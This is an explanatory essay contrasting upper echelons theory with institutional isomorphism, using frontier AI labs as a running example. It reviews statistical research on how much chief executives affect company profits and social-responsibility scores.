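# Upper echelons theory versus institutional isomorphism in explaining how companies, including AI labs, behave

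## Two explanations of why companies behave as they do

According to upper echelons theory, a company's choices reflect the experience, values and personality of its top managers. Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organisations in the same field become similar under pressure for legitimacy (acceptance as a proper organisation of their kind), whether or not the similarity makes them more efficient. Two sociologists described institutional isomorphism in 1983, and two management scholars set out upper echelons theory in 1984.

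The theories suggest different outcomes if the board of a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, replaced its chief executive with someone of quite different convictions. If companies reflect their leaders, the lab would change when it releases models, how much it spends on safety research and which contracts it accepts. Who runs AI companies would then matter a great deal to anyone worried about their conduct. If companies mostly reflect the governments, investors, rivals and professions around them, the new chief executive would probably end up doing much what the predecessor did, and the rules and expectations that apply to all the labs would matter more than any appointment.

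### Upper echelons theory

In the early 1980s most scholars explained a company's strategy by the economics of its industry, the inertia of large organisations and the constraints of the environment, and paid little attention to its managers. In *Upper Echelons*, Hambrick and Mason (1984) brought managers back into the explanation, arguing that strategic choices and performance are "partially predicted by managerial background characteristics". Critics sometimes overlook "partially" and attack a stronger claim than Hambrick and Mason made.

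Hambrick and Mason's argument rests on bounded rationality, the idea that people know too little and can calculate too little to find the best option in a complicated situation. A chief executive receives more reports, forecasts and rumours than anyone could take in. Hambrick and Mason argue that managers select among them based on what they already know and assume, and on the values they use to rank possible outcomes. In *Upper Echelons Theory*, a review of later research, Bekos and Chari (2026) describe this selection as a filter with three steps: a limited field of vision, selective perception, and interpretation.

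In a hypothetical example of these steps, two labs each learn, weeks before releasing a new model, that it is good at finding security holes in banking software. One lab's head came up through security research and reads the test reports herself. The other's came up through sales and mostly follows customer numbers, so he sees the finding only as a line in a weekly summary. Their fields of vision therefore differ. Even when both read the full report, they perceive different parts of it: she focuses on a safeguard that failed, and he focuses on the estimated repair time. She then interprets the failure as a warning about the whole model and delays the release, while he interprets it as an ordinary bug that engineers can fix after launch and goes ahead. Neither has been careless or irrational, and a board that looked only at the facts available to the two companies could not have predicted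 which one would delay.

*Upper echelons theory* (Hambrick, 2007), an update of the original article, lists personality alongside experience and values as influences on how executives interpret situations. Hambrick and Mason expected the whole top management team to predict a company's choices better than its chief executive does, because chief executives share power. Bekos and Chari report a later qualification: a team is worth studying as a team only where its members make decisions together, and in many companies the managers each deal separately with the chief executive. Replacing one person could therefore change a lot at one lab and little at another, even if the theory is right about both.

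Testing any of this requires some measure of what executives believe, but executives rarely take psychological tests, so researchers use background characteristics as proxies. *How influential is experience*, a study of managers' backgrounds and thinking in large diversified firms, quotes Hambrick and Mason's list: age, time in the organisation, the departments a manager has worked in, education, social origins and financial position. In the studies that Bekos and Chari review, younger managers take more risks and invest more in research. Managers who rose through production or accounting focus on efficiency, while those from marketing or product development favour innovation and growth. Long-serving managers tend to be more attached to the status quo. Researchers like these measures because the data are in public archives, where others can check them.

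This approach has a considerable drawback. Hambrick and Mason conceded that "some important but complex psychological issues are bypassed", and hoped that later studies would fill the gap, but more than twenty years later few had. *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons*, a study of how executives processed information in the financial crisis, quotes Hambrick's 2007 judgment that the route from an executive's profile to a strategic choice was "largely a mystery". If companies with younger chief executives spend more on research, the reason might be that younger executives have more appetite for risk or more recent technical training, or that boards of research-heavy companies tend to hire young people. In the last case the filter plays no part, because the company chose the leader to suit a strategy it already had.

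The loss seems worse than usual for AI labs, because these measures leave out what one would presumably most like to know about a lab's head, which is how dangerous they think advanced AI is. Two lab heads of the same age, with the same doctorate and first employer, count as identical even if one thinks advanced AI could end human civilisation and the other finds the idea silly.

### Institutional isomorphism

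DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations are so alike, at a time when most theories of organisation set out to explain why they differ. They had noticed that new fields of activity start out diverse and then become more uniform. American textbook publishing, for instance, began with many kinds of firm and ended with two, the big generalist and the small specialist. The people in charge were mostly trying to improve their own organisations, but their combined efforts made the organisations more and more similar.

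This happens within an organisational field, which consists of organisations that deal with and watch one another, including key suppliers, customers, regulators and rivals. A field is broader than an industry, and DiMaggio and Powell insisted that researchers have to find out whether one exists. The signs are that organisations interact more, form a hierarchy and alliances, have more information about one another to keep up with, and come to see themselves as engaged in a common enterprise. A field of frontier AI would include the labs, their chip makers, cloud companies, large business customers, government agencies and the outside researchers who test models.

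DiMaggio and Powell distinguished three kinds of pressure within a field. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on and from the expectations of wider society. For example, a charity hires an accountant to meet the requirements of tax law, and a factory fits pollution controls to comply with environmental law. The pressure can also be gentle. In one study that DiMaggio and Powell cite, neighbourhood associations devoted to participatory democracy ended up building hierarchies because this made it easier to deal with the hierarchical foundations that funded them.

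Mimetic pressure is the pressure to copy peers when nobody knows what works. If the technology is poorly understood or the goals are vague, imitation takes little effort and gives an answer that will probably do. DiMaggio and Powell give the example of a large public television station that took a consulting firm's advice and reorganised itself into divisions, as big corporations do. Its managers doubted that the new structure was more efficient but believed it would impress corporate sponsors. Some of the divisions ended up duplicating each other's work. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, identifies the station as WNET in New York and adds that it was also under coercive pressure, since it depended partly on federal money that the Reagan administration had slashed. Real cases often mix different kinds of pressure, and DiMaggio and Powell warned that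 observers cannot always tell them apart.

Normative pressure comes from the shared standards of a profession, which people learn in training and carry from employer to employer. Harrison retells what Powell saw from his office window at Yale's management school in 1979. Students who came to campus in jeans and loud colours would dash into the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms to change into white shirts and navy jackets. They did this because they had learned how people in that line of work dress, not because a law required it.

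DiMaggio and Powell thought that companies become alike mainly through hiring. In their account, companies recruit from the same few schools, poach staff from one another and promote from the same departments, so the people who reach the top are nearly indistinguishable. They cite a study of Wisconsin school superintendents whose backgrounds and outlook were so similar that their later careers looked random.

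Hambrick and Mason used education and career to tell managers apart, but DiMaggio and Powell argued that education and career make managers alike. If every plausible successor has a similar background, replacing the chief executive will change little, even at a company where the chief executive has complete freedom to act. This is harder for upper echelons theory to answer than the familiar objection that leaders are constrained. Founders are an exception because nobody had to select them for the job, and they may run many of the companies in a young industry.

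Market competition can also make organisations alike, for reasons unrelated to legitimacy, by removing or punishing those that differ. This is called competitive isomorphism. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture that reused the title of the 1983 article, Powell (2023) said that where competition is fierce and weak performers fail, organisations in the same niche will come to resemble one another for that reason alone. Without such competition, he said, they may still converge, provided that they belong to a well-structured field and have at least one of the following: common regulation, uncertainty about what counts as success, or an active profession.

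We can often tell which process is at work by looking at what happens to a company that stays different. A lab that refused to buy more computing power while its rivals bought all they could would soon have worse models and fewer customers, even without pressure from regulators or professional bodies. A lab that declined to publish a safety policy might keep all its customers but lose standing with officials, journalists and the researchers it hoped to hire. The distinction can blur if large customers begin to demand a safety policy before they sign, because publishing one then becomes a way of competing.

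DiMaggio and Powell's theory also has problems, several of which Powell listed in the lecture. Coercive isomorphism closely resembles resource dependence, an older idea that organisations comply with whoever controls what they need. The different pressures can also work against each other, such as when two professions inside one company disagree about how to do the job. Beckert (2010) argues that the mechanisms that make organisations alike can, in other conditions, make them more different. For example, if two labs depend on different governments that make opposite demands, coercion will make the labs less alike. Evidence of isomorphism therefore has to show that companies became more alike, not just that they came under pressure or gave in to it.

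### Managerial discretion

In 1987, Donald Hambrick, the co-author of upper echelons theory, and Sydney Finkelstein proposed managerial discretion as a link between the two positions. The term means the range of choices open to a top manager in a given industry and company. In *Managerial Discretion*, Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler describe it as the theme that connects scholars who stress executives' influence with those, such as DiMaggio and Powell, who stress the constraints on executives.

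Managers' discretion depends on their company's environment, the organisation itself and their own abilities. The head of a gas utility with regulated prices and one standard product has less to decide than the head of a company in a young software market. A large old company with settled routines and a strong board is harder to change than a small one with cash to spare. Some managers also see options that others in the same job would miss, or have the political skill to get an unpopular option accepted.

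A leader's character should show in what the company does only where the leader has wide discretion. Bekos and Chari review evidence that fits this prediction. The make-up of top teams mattered more for strategic change in the computer industry than in natural gas, and the characteristics of chief executives mattered more for performance in the United States than in Japan. Discretion also varies from one decision to the next. An AI lab's chief executive may be free to choose a release date but have no say over which countries the company can sell to.

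Discretion is easy to misuse as an explanation, because one can always say afterwards that it was wide if a leader mattered and narrow if not. It explains something only when researchers measure it beforehand and independently of the leader's effect. Counting the leader as a source of discretion makes this harder, because the size of the constraint then depends partly on who faces it. When a chief executive refuses a demand that every rival treated as unavoidable, it is hard to tell whether the executive was unusual or the demand was weaker than it looked.

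In a footnote to their article, DiMaggio and Powell wrote that their theory is about what determines the range of options that managers regard as rational or prudent, not about what goes on in managers' heads. This suggests a neater division between the two explanations, in which institutional pressure sets most of the options and the leader chooses among them.

### Differences between companies and the level they share

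Evidence for one theory often doesn't count against the other because the two explain different things. Upper echelons theory explains differences between companies, such as why one spends more than another, while institutional isomorphism explains the level they share and how closely they cluster around it.

In an invented example, two firms are rich and two are poor, and in each pair one chief executive is keen on safety research and the other is indifferent. In an early year, the four firms spend an average of $100 million on safety. Being rich or poor moves a firm $29 million above or below that average, and having a keen or indifferent chief executive moves it another $19 million up or down. Some years later, governments and customers expect safety work from every firm. Average spending has doubled to $200 million, and wealth and leadership each make a tenth of the difference they used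 to.

| Firm | Chief executive | Early spending ($ million) | Later spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (poor) | Indifferent | 52 | 195.2 |
| B (poor) | Keen | 90 | 199.0 |
| C (rich) | Indifferent | 110 | 201.0 |
| D (rich) | Keen | 148 | 204.8 |

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the early year the variance is 1,202, and the chief executives contribute 19 squared, or 361, which is 30 percent of it. In the later year the variance is 12.02, and they contribute 1.9 squared, or 3.61, which is again 30 percent. Researchers call this share the CEO effect, and someone who studied each year separately would report that it had not changed.

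In dollars, the chief executive's effect is a tenth of what it was. Replacing firm A's indifferent chief executive with a keen one in the early year would have raised its spending from $52 million to $90 million, or by 73 percent. Later, the same change would raise it from $195.2 million to $199 million, or by about 2 percent. A CEO effect of 30 percent is therefore compatible with very strong isomorphism. Judging whether the choice of leader matters requires knowing how large the remaining differences between firms are, as well as what share of them is due to CEOs.

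When the variance is calculated across both years together, the jump in spending between them accounts for about 80 percent of it, and the chief executives' share falls below 6 percent. The jump would not prove isomorphism, because cheaper computing, richer firms or competition could also have doubled everyone's spending. DiMaggio and Powell remarked that the standard statistical methods of their discipline are better suited to explaining variety than to explaining its absence. The example supports their remark, because comparing firms within one year cannot explain why all four spend close to $200 million.

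The two theories can also explain different stages in the spread of a practice. DiMaggio and Powell thought that early adopters usually want better performance and that later ones want legitimacy. An unusual leader might then start a practice that the rest of the field copies, and the leader's influence would be so widespread that it no longer showed up as a difference between companies.

The two theories do conflict about uncertainty. Both start from managers who cannot work out the best answer. Bekos and Chari report that executives under heavy demands fall back on their own experience and dispositions, which should make companies differ more. DiMaggio and Powell expected managers who do not know what works to look at what other companies are doing, so companies should become more alike. Frontier labs work under a great deal of uncertainty, so their conduct ought to be most informative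 on this point.

| Event | Upper echelons theory | Institutional isomorphism |
|---|---|---|
| A company's leader changes | Its choices shift towards the new leader's outlook, and shift further where discretion is wide | Little changes, especially if the successor has the same training and career as the predecessor |
| A regulator acts | Leaders read the rule differently, and companies differ wherever it leaves them room | The companies under the rule move to a new common level and the spread between them shrinks |
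| Uncertainty rises | Leaders rely on their own experience and companies drift apart | Companies copy peers that look successful or legitimate and draw together |

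## How much of company profit varies with the chief executive

If companies reflect their leaders, something measurable should change when one leader replaces another. Since 1972, researchers have mostly looked for that change in profits, which listed companies publish every year and which can be compared across industries.

Profit is an awkward test of either theory. Two companies with the same structure and policies can earn very different profits, so differences in profit aren't evidence against institutional isomorphism. A chief executive can also change what a company does without changing what it earns. Still, studies of profit are the longest-running attempt to measure how much leaders matter, and both sides cite them.

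### Splitting the variance step by step

Two sociologists, Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor, began this line of research in 1972 with a study of the profits of 167 American companies from 1946 to 1965. They asked how much of the remaining variation in profit leaders could explain after accounting for the state of the economy, the industry and the company. Their method, sequential variance decomposition, is still the most common.

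The analyst starts with one profit figure for each company in each year and tries to predict it in stages. The first prediction is the average for all companies that year. The analyst then adds the average for the industry, then for the company, and finally for the years under each chief executive. Each stage adds a set of dummy variables, which equal 1 where a label such as "1958" or "shipbuilding" applies and 0 elsewhere. After each stage the analyst calculates R-squared, the share of the total variance in profit that the predictions account for. The CEO effect is the rise in R-squared at the last stage.

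In an invented example, two companies in the same industry each change their chief executive after the second year. The figures are profit as a percentage of sales.

| Company | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 24 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 7 |

The overall average is 12 and the variance is 50. Every year averages 12, so the year step accounts for none of the variance, and there is no industry step because both companies are in the same industry. Company P averages 17 and company Q averages 7, each 5 points from the overall average, which accounts for 25 of the 50, or 50 percent. Profits averaged 21 and then 13 under P's two chief executives, and 3 and then 11 under Q's. Each of these averages is 4 points from the average for that company, which accounts for another 16, or 32 percent. The remaining 9, or 18 percent, comes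 from changes in profit during each chief executive's time in office.

The result depends heavily on the order of the steps. If the analyst enters the chief executives first, their four averages account for 82 percent of the variance, compared with 32 percent when they were entered after the companies in the same data. The companies then add nothing, because P's average can be calculated from the averages under its two leaders.

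In real companies, too, the estimated effect of chief executives depends on the order in which factors enter the statistical model. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, analysed about 1,400 American companies from 1993 to 2012. Chief executives explained 18.0 percent of the variance in return on assets (profit divided by total assets) when entered last, and 52.8 percent when entered first. The larger figure is almost the same as the 53.1 percent that industry (9.3), company (25.8) and chief executive (18.0) explain together in the usual order. Entering chief executives first therefore credits them with differences in profitability that come from industry and company, such as those between a drug company and a supermarket chain.

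Most researchers enter chief executives last because the industry and the company were usually there before them. This cautious choice probably gives leaders too little credit, because a company's average includes the results of its own chief executives, and one who permanently improves the company also raises the average they are compared with. The effect of a chief executive who stays for the whole period can't be separated from the company's, and Quigley and Graffin dropped companies that had only one. The method measures differences between successive leaders of the same company, which is close to what a board wants to know when it considers replacing one.

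Lieberson and O'Connor's own figure was 14.5 percent of the variance in return on sales (profit divided by revenue), and they seem to have been unsure how to interpret it. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, quote them as writing that the leadership effect "does matter" and, a few pages later, that an emphasis on leadership may overlook "far more powerful environmental influences". Most later estimates for American companies fell between 10 and 20 percent, and researchers continued to disagree about what they showed. In 1978 Pfeffer and Salancik described the leader's effect as "dwarfed" by those of industry and company, whereas Hambrick, writing in 2007, thought that similar figures showed considerable influence.

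The American results in Crossland and Hambrick's *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives* (2007) are typical. The year accounted for about 4 percent of the variance in return on assets, the industry for 12 percent, the company for 19 percent and the chief executive for 13 percent, with 52 percent unexplained. These figures depend on the statistical technique. Another technique, applied to the same companies, gave a CEO effect of 30.4 percent, which Hambrick and Quigley suspect is inflated.

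Crossland and Hambrick compared 100 American, 100 German and 100 Japanese companies over 15 years and found a substantially larger CEO effect in the United States than in Germany or Japan. They had expected this because national values, ownership patterns and the way boards work give American chief executives more room to act. Lieberson and O'Connor had already found that leaders made more difference in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and more in industries where companies spent heavily on advertising. Both results are consistent with the idea that a leader's effect depends on managerial discretion.

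A small CEO effect could also mean that successive leaders are alike, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of hiring would suggest. A variance decomposition measures how much results differed among the people who got the job, not how much a different sort of person could have done, so it cannot distinguish constrained leaders from similar ones.

### The rise since the 1950s

American chief executives became far more prominent between the 1950s and the 1990s. Their pay rose, newspapers wrote about them more, and boards became more willing to fire them. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, asked whether their effect on company performance had also grown. The sample covered 1950 to 2009 and contained 18,467 company-years, 1,015 companies and 2,732 chief executives in 30 industries. They chose half of the industries at random from those with enough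 sizeable companies throughout the 60 years, and the other half from industries that qualified for at least ten years, so that the sample could include new and dying industries.

Before the mid-1970s, few companies used the title of chief executive, and either the president or the chairman might be in charge. Lieberson and O'Connor had recorded a change of leader whenever either post changed hands, so they must have counted many changes when the same person was still in charge. Quigley and Hambrick searched newspapers and company filings to identify who actually ran each company.

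They then split the variance in each of three 20-year periods, using both the sequential method and a multilevel model. The multilevel model groups years within chief executives, chief executives within companies, and companies within industries, and estimates how much variation arises at each level. The table gives their results for return on sales. All rows except the last show sequential figures.

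| Share of variance (%) | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Industry | 38.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Company | 41.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Chief executive | 4.1 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Unexplained | 12.3 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Chief executive (multilevel model) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 26.4 |

The CEO effect also rose from each period to the next for return on assets and for the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, with both methods. The average across all three measures and both methods was between 10 and 12 percent for 20-year periods ending before the mid-1980s and around 20 percent for those ending after 2000.

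These shares understate the change because total variance also grew. The standard deviation of return on sales in a given year rose from 3.9 percentage points in the first period to 12.4 in the last. Multiplying it by the square root of the chief executive's share of variance gives a rough estimate of the typical difference associated with a chief executive, which rose from about 0.8 points to about 5.

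By the same conversion, the typical difference between industries was about 2.4 points of profit in both the first period and the last. Industry's share of the variance nevertheless fell by nine-tenths, because the profits of companies within each industry moved much further apart.

Someone who expects every field to grow more uniform would not have predicted that, although profits can diverge while structures and policies converge. Quigley and Hambrick also cite evidence that the strategies of companies in the same industry became more varied between 1980 and 2000, which bears more directly on isomorphism than profits do.

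They suggest several causes without testing them. Investors began to demand the highest possible returns, which pushed chief executives to take bolder risks. Competition sped up, so good and bad judgement had larger consequences. Leaders also had more options, including foreign markets, outsourcing and alliances. The leaders may have changed too. In the 1950s almost all of them had spent decades rising through one company. By the 1990s boards often hired outsiders in the hope of change, so successive leaders probably had less in common.

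Profits may also have become more erratic. The unexplained share of the variation in profit more than tripled over the 60 years, and if some luck is mistaken for the effect of leadership, that error could have grown too.

### Profits made of random numbers

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that earlier researchers had credited chief executives with variation in profit that was due to chance. He first ran the usual analysis on large American companies from 1993 to 2012, which attributed 17.7 percent of the variation in profit to chief executives. He then kept every company, year and chief executive the same but replaced the profits with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. No chief executive could have influenced these numbers, so the analysis should have attributed none of the variation to them, but it attributed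 an average of 13.3 percent over 100 trials.

Suppose a company's profits depend only on luck. Over a chief executive's tenure of five or six years, good and bad luck won't cancel exactly, so average profit will be somewhat above or below the company's norm. The decomposition attributes that entire gap to the chief executive. Across thousands of short tenures, these gaps make up a sizeable share of the variance.

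After the analyst subtracts their overall average, N random numbers can still vary in N − 1 independent ways, and the variation is on average equally large in each. Each added dummy variable that brings new information accounts for one of these ways, so k such dummies should explain about k/(N − 1) of the variance by chance alone.

Each company adds one dummy fewer than it had chief executives. If a company had three, for example, the analyst can work out the third leader's average from the company's average and the other two leaders' averages. Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's experiment with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies and 20,348 company-years. That means 2,228 added dummies, so the formula gives an expected CEO effect of 2,228/20,347, or 11 percent, and their results matched the formula at every step.

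| Step | Added dummies | Expected share of noise (%) | Share that Quigley and Graffin found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 19 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Industry | 212 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Company | 1,186 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Chief executive | 2,228 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The same number also follows from the length of tenures. An average over n random years keeps 1/n of the yearly variance. The sample has about 5.6 years per chief executive, so the averages under each one keep 17.8 percent of that variance. It has about 14.5 years per company, so company averages keep 6.9 percent, which the company step and the steps before it have already accounted for. The difference is again about 11 percent. It comes from short tenures, so a larger sample would not reduce it unless the chief executives also stayed longer.

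Fitza's figure was higher, 13.3 percent, because he kept chief executives who appear for a single year. Their average profit is simply that year's profit, so the model fits it perfectly whatever it was. When Quigley and Graffin put these people back into their own sample, random numbers gave 13.0 percent. They had also counted about a thousand more chief executives than the 2,634 Fitza reported, and attributed the difference to a typing error. But dividing 2,634 by one less than his number of company-years gives 13.3 percent, so he may have reported the number of dummy variables added to the model instead of the number of people.

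Fitza subtracted the result on random numbers from the 17.7 percent in the real data and concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent could clearly be distinguished from chance.

This subtraction takes away too much, because chance produces 13.3 percent when all of the variance is noise, but a good part of the variance in real profits comes from lasting differences between companies and industries. In Quigley and Graffin's real data, 44.4 percent of the variance remains unexplained after all four steps, spread over the 16,702 degrees of freedom left after fitting the dummies. If each of the 2,228 dummies for chief executives absorbed as much noise as one of these remaining degrees of freedom, chance would account for about 6 of the 18 percentage points, leaving 12.

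Quigley and Graffin used adjusted R-squared, which corrects the share of variance explained for the number of explanatory variables. For N observations and k variables, it is 1 − (1 − R²) × (N − 1)/(N − k − 1). With 3,645 dummy variables, the formula multiplies the unexplained share by about 1.22. In the random data, the unexplained share rises from 82 percent to almost 100, so the apparent explanatory power disappears, as it should. In the real data, it rises from 44.4 to about 54 percent, and the share attributed to chief executives falls from 18.0 to 13.0 percent. Earlier studies that reported plain R-squared therefore overstated the CEO effect, but by much less than Fitza thought.

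The multilevel model attributed 21.8 percent of the variance in real profits to chief executives, and 0.1 percent of the variance in random numbers. It avoids Fitza's problem because it accounts for how much averages over a few years would differ by luck, and counts only the variation beyond that as a CEO effect. The CEO effect is larger than 13.0 percent mostly because the model does not enter companies before chief executives. Entering companies first credits each company with the average effect of its own chief executives. With about 2.6 chief executives per company, this shifts roughly 39 percent of the variance between them to the company effect. Scaling up 13.0 percent to correct for this gives a little over 20 percent.

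An effect of 21.8 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points of return on assets, which is large in a sample where the average company earned 4.6 percent. If the estimate measures leadership, an unusually good or bad appointment could double a typical company's return or reduce it to zero.

### Luck that lasts

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects a company, the CEO effect is "almost indistinguishable from the effect of chance" whichever method one uses. The random numbers in his 2014 experiment were independent of one another, so a lucky year did not make the next year more likely to be lucky. Real luck often lasts longer, since a company that happens to own the right patent may profit from it for several years, and a lawsuit can go on just as long.

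Neither adjusted R-squared nor the ordinary multilevel model corrects for luck that lasts, since both assume that the unexplained part of one year's profit is unrelated to the next year's. If half of each year's luck carries over into the following year and leaders have no influence, a five-year average keeps about 45 percent of the yearly variance, compared with 20 percent if luck were independent from year to year. A simple multilevel model with chief executives as its only level would then show a CEO effect of about 31 percent. Adding companies to the model would shift some of that effect to them, but by no means all of it.

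This makes the rise that Quigley and Hambrick found harder to interpret. They used a multilevel model as well as the sequential method, and the multilevel model protects the finding against luck that changes every year. It offers little protection if luck lasting three or four years affected companies more in the 1990s than in the 1950s.

Quigley and Graffin conceded that they could not account for luck that coincides with a chief executive's tenure. Their example of bad luck was Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. Their example of good luck was a chief executive who launches a product that the predecessor developed. But they argued that such luck would hide a distinctive leader as often as it made an ordinary one look distinctive, so it should cancel out over many chief executives.

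I don't think that works, and the reason is

 that the CEO effect is a variance. Luck can cancel out of an average, but independent luck always adds to a variance. Take four chief executives, two whose skill adds 3 points to profit and two whose lack of it costs 3, and let luck add 4 points for one of each pair and subtract 4 for the other. Their results are 7, −1, 1 and −7. Two of them now look more ordinary than they are, just as Quigley and Graffin say, but the variance has risen from 9 to 25.

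Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used a multilevel model that accounts for the persistence of profits. This can help to separate luck from a chief executive's influence, because a run of luck fades gradually, whoever is in office, while a leader's influence should begin and end with the tenure. They found that Fitza was unwarranted in claiming that the effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance. They also rejected the much larger estimates that others had recently published, such as the 38.5 percent from Hambrick and Quigley's CEO-in-context method, which compares each chief executive with the conditions inherited from the predecessor. Their position seems the best supported in this dispute, because they model the lasting luck that Quigley and Graffin left out and still find an effect.

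Another way to separate a chief executive's effect from luck is to study people who have run two companies, since luck at one shouldn't carry over to the next. Hambrick and Quigley report that Bertrand and Schoar found in 2003 that chief executives associated with unusually high or low returns on assets at one company tended to show the same pattern at the other. However, only about 5 to 7 percent of the chief executives in Mackey's sample had led more than one company, and she concluded that companies had hired them because they were unusually effective.

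### Predicting profits the model has not seen

Nearly all of these researchers measured how well chief executives account for profits already in the analysis. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, published in *Management Science* in June 2025, applies a stricter test by fitting machine-learning models to one part of the data and testing them on another. Including chief executives in the models made no substantial difference to the accuracy of the predictions, and close to 100 variants of the model gave the same result.

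Weak prediction casts doubt on a CEO effect of 20 percent, because a leader who reliably adds several points to profit should help predict it. But a chief executive can influence profit without making it much easier to predict. Adding the chief executive's name to a model that already includes a company's recent profits improves its predictions little, because those profits already reflect whatever the leader has contributed so far.

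*Contextualized CEO Effect*, a more recent research talk, offers a reply based on the premise that a chief executive's influence depends on the fit between person and company, which ordinary data tables do not capture. Adding text about leaders' biographies and companies' circumstances raised the share of variance predicted in new data by 3.54 percentage points. The gain is small, and some of it may have little to do with leadership because the text also describes the company.

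Researchers also disagree about how long a leader's influence takes to appear. *Replication Study of “The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation*, a preprint that revisits Fitza's work with data from 1999 to 2024, reports that company finances dominate predictions for the current year, while the influence of chief executives grows until the third year. By contrast, Quigley and Graffin found that the CEO effect rose slightly when they looked at profits a year later, but fell substantially at two and three years. The preprint complicates the comparison by counting pay as a characteristic of the chief executive, since boards set pay partly according to how the company is doing.

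The two theories make opposite predictions about what happens under uncertainty, and the 2008 financial crisis allowed a test. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, tracked the CEO effect before, during and after the crisis. The effect on accounting profits fell during the crisis and then recovered, in both China and the United States. The effect on market-based performance, which depends on what investors think a company is worth, rose.

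These results do not clearly support either theory. The fall in accounting profits could mean that leaders copied one another, or equally that a collapse in demand outweighed whatever they did. The rise in the market measure might reflect real differences between leaders, or only that investors paid more attention to leaders when other information was scarce.

### Which quality of the leader matters

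A dummy variable for a chief executive records only the years in which that person held the job, not their age, training, personality or beliefs. Quigley and Hambrick state that their method does not show which specific qualities lead to good or bad results. The variable also captures the effects of anything else that came and went with the person, such as a finance director who arrived at the same time or an unusually patient board.

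The share of profit variation associated with chief executives does not prove that they caused that variation. Boards often replace a chief executive after a bad run, and profits that have fallen unusually far tend to recover somewhat whoever is in charge. Some researchers therefore prefer to study exogenous successions, in which the previous leader died, fell ill or retired in the ordinary way.

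Upper echelons theory is also narrower than the claim that leaders matter, because it traces their influence to their experience, values and personality. A large CEO effect on profit could come from competence instead. Two leaders might read the market the same way and choose the same strategy, but one might carry it out better.

To connect the effect to a trait, researchers must also estimate each chief executive's effect and compare the estimates with biographies. Hambrick and Quigley describe a 2010 study by Bamber, Jiang and Wang that did this for earnings forecasts and found that chief executives with a background in accounting or finance forecast more accurately. This is harder for profit, because opposite beliefs can produce equal profits. If one chief executive believes in slow growth and another in buying up rivals, and their companies earn the same, the decomposition will show no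 difference between them, even if their beliefs decided almost everything the companies did.

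## How much chief executives shape deliberate conduct such as social responsibility

A company can decide directly whether to replace a polluting boiler, raise its lowest wages or publish its injury figures, while its profit depends partly on luck. Luck therefore obscures a chief executive's influence less in this kind of conduct than in profit. Conduct is also closer than financial performance to what people want to know about AI labs, such as how a new chief executive would affect safety testing.

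Wernicke, Sajko and Boone studied corporate social responsibility (CSR) in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (2022). CSR consists of voluntary policies that go beyond what the law requires and benefit people other than the owners. In a 2007 United Nations survey they cite, 71 percent of companies put the chief executive in charge of CSR.

They argue that chance does not affect CSR at all because a company engages in it deliberately, but that goes too far, at least for the scores they use. Their main source is KLD, an investment firm that rates American companies. KLD adds a point for each strength on a list and subtracts one for each concern. An oil spill can add a concern that nobody decided on, and KLD has changed its list and methods over the years. Still, a score built mostly from programmes and policies should contain much less luck than a profit figure.

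### Comparing leaders with their predecessors

The usual variance decomposition measures each chief executive against the company's average over the whole period, which includes the years under their successors. Hambrick and Quigley designed the CEO-in-context method to avoid this. Wernicke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company whose three successive chief executives score 5, 10 and 12 over equally long tenures. The average is 9, so the usual method puts the second leader's contribution at 1. But she raised the company's score from 5 to 10, so her contribution is 5 when measured against her predecessor.

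For real companies, Wernicke and colleagues predicted each company's yearly CSR score in four steps. They started with the calendar year. They then added the average score of the other companies in the industry that year, leaving out the company itself so that its own leader could not affect the average. Third, they added three measures from the two years before the chief executive took over: the company's CSR score, its return on assets, and the ratio of its current assets to its current liabilities, which shows how much money it had to spare. Finally, they added a dummy variable for each chief executive. Because the earlier CSR score is used as a predictor, the method compares a leader's scores with those that usually follow from a similar starting point, instead of simply subtracting as in the example.

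The main sample contained 1,199 chief executives who took office at 819 American companies between 1993 and 2015 and stayed at least two years. Wernicke and colleagues left out banks and other heavily regulated businesses. They repeated the analysis with a second set of ratings, Asset4, for 380 chief executives at 298 companies from 2004 to 2015. To avoid attributing random variation to chief executives, they used adjusted R-squared for both sets of ratings.

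| Share of variance in CSR (%) | KLD | Asset4 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Industry | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Inherited company conditions | 33.8 | 42.7 |
| Chief executive | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Unexplained | 28.4 | 11.9 |

The year and the industry together account for only 8 percent of the variance in the KLD scores. This small share is compatible with institutional isomorphism, because pressures that affect all American companies alike cannot explain differences between them. A general rise in standards would be even harder to see in the Asset4 scores. Asset4 scores each company every year relative to all the others it covers, so if every company improved by the same amount, no score would change.

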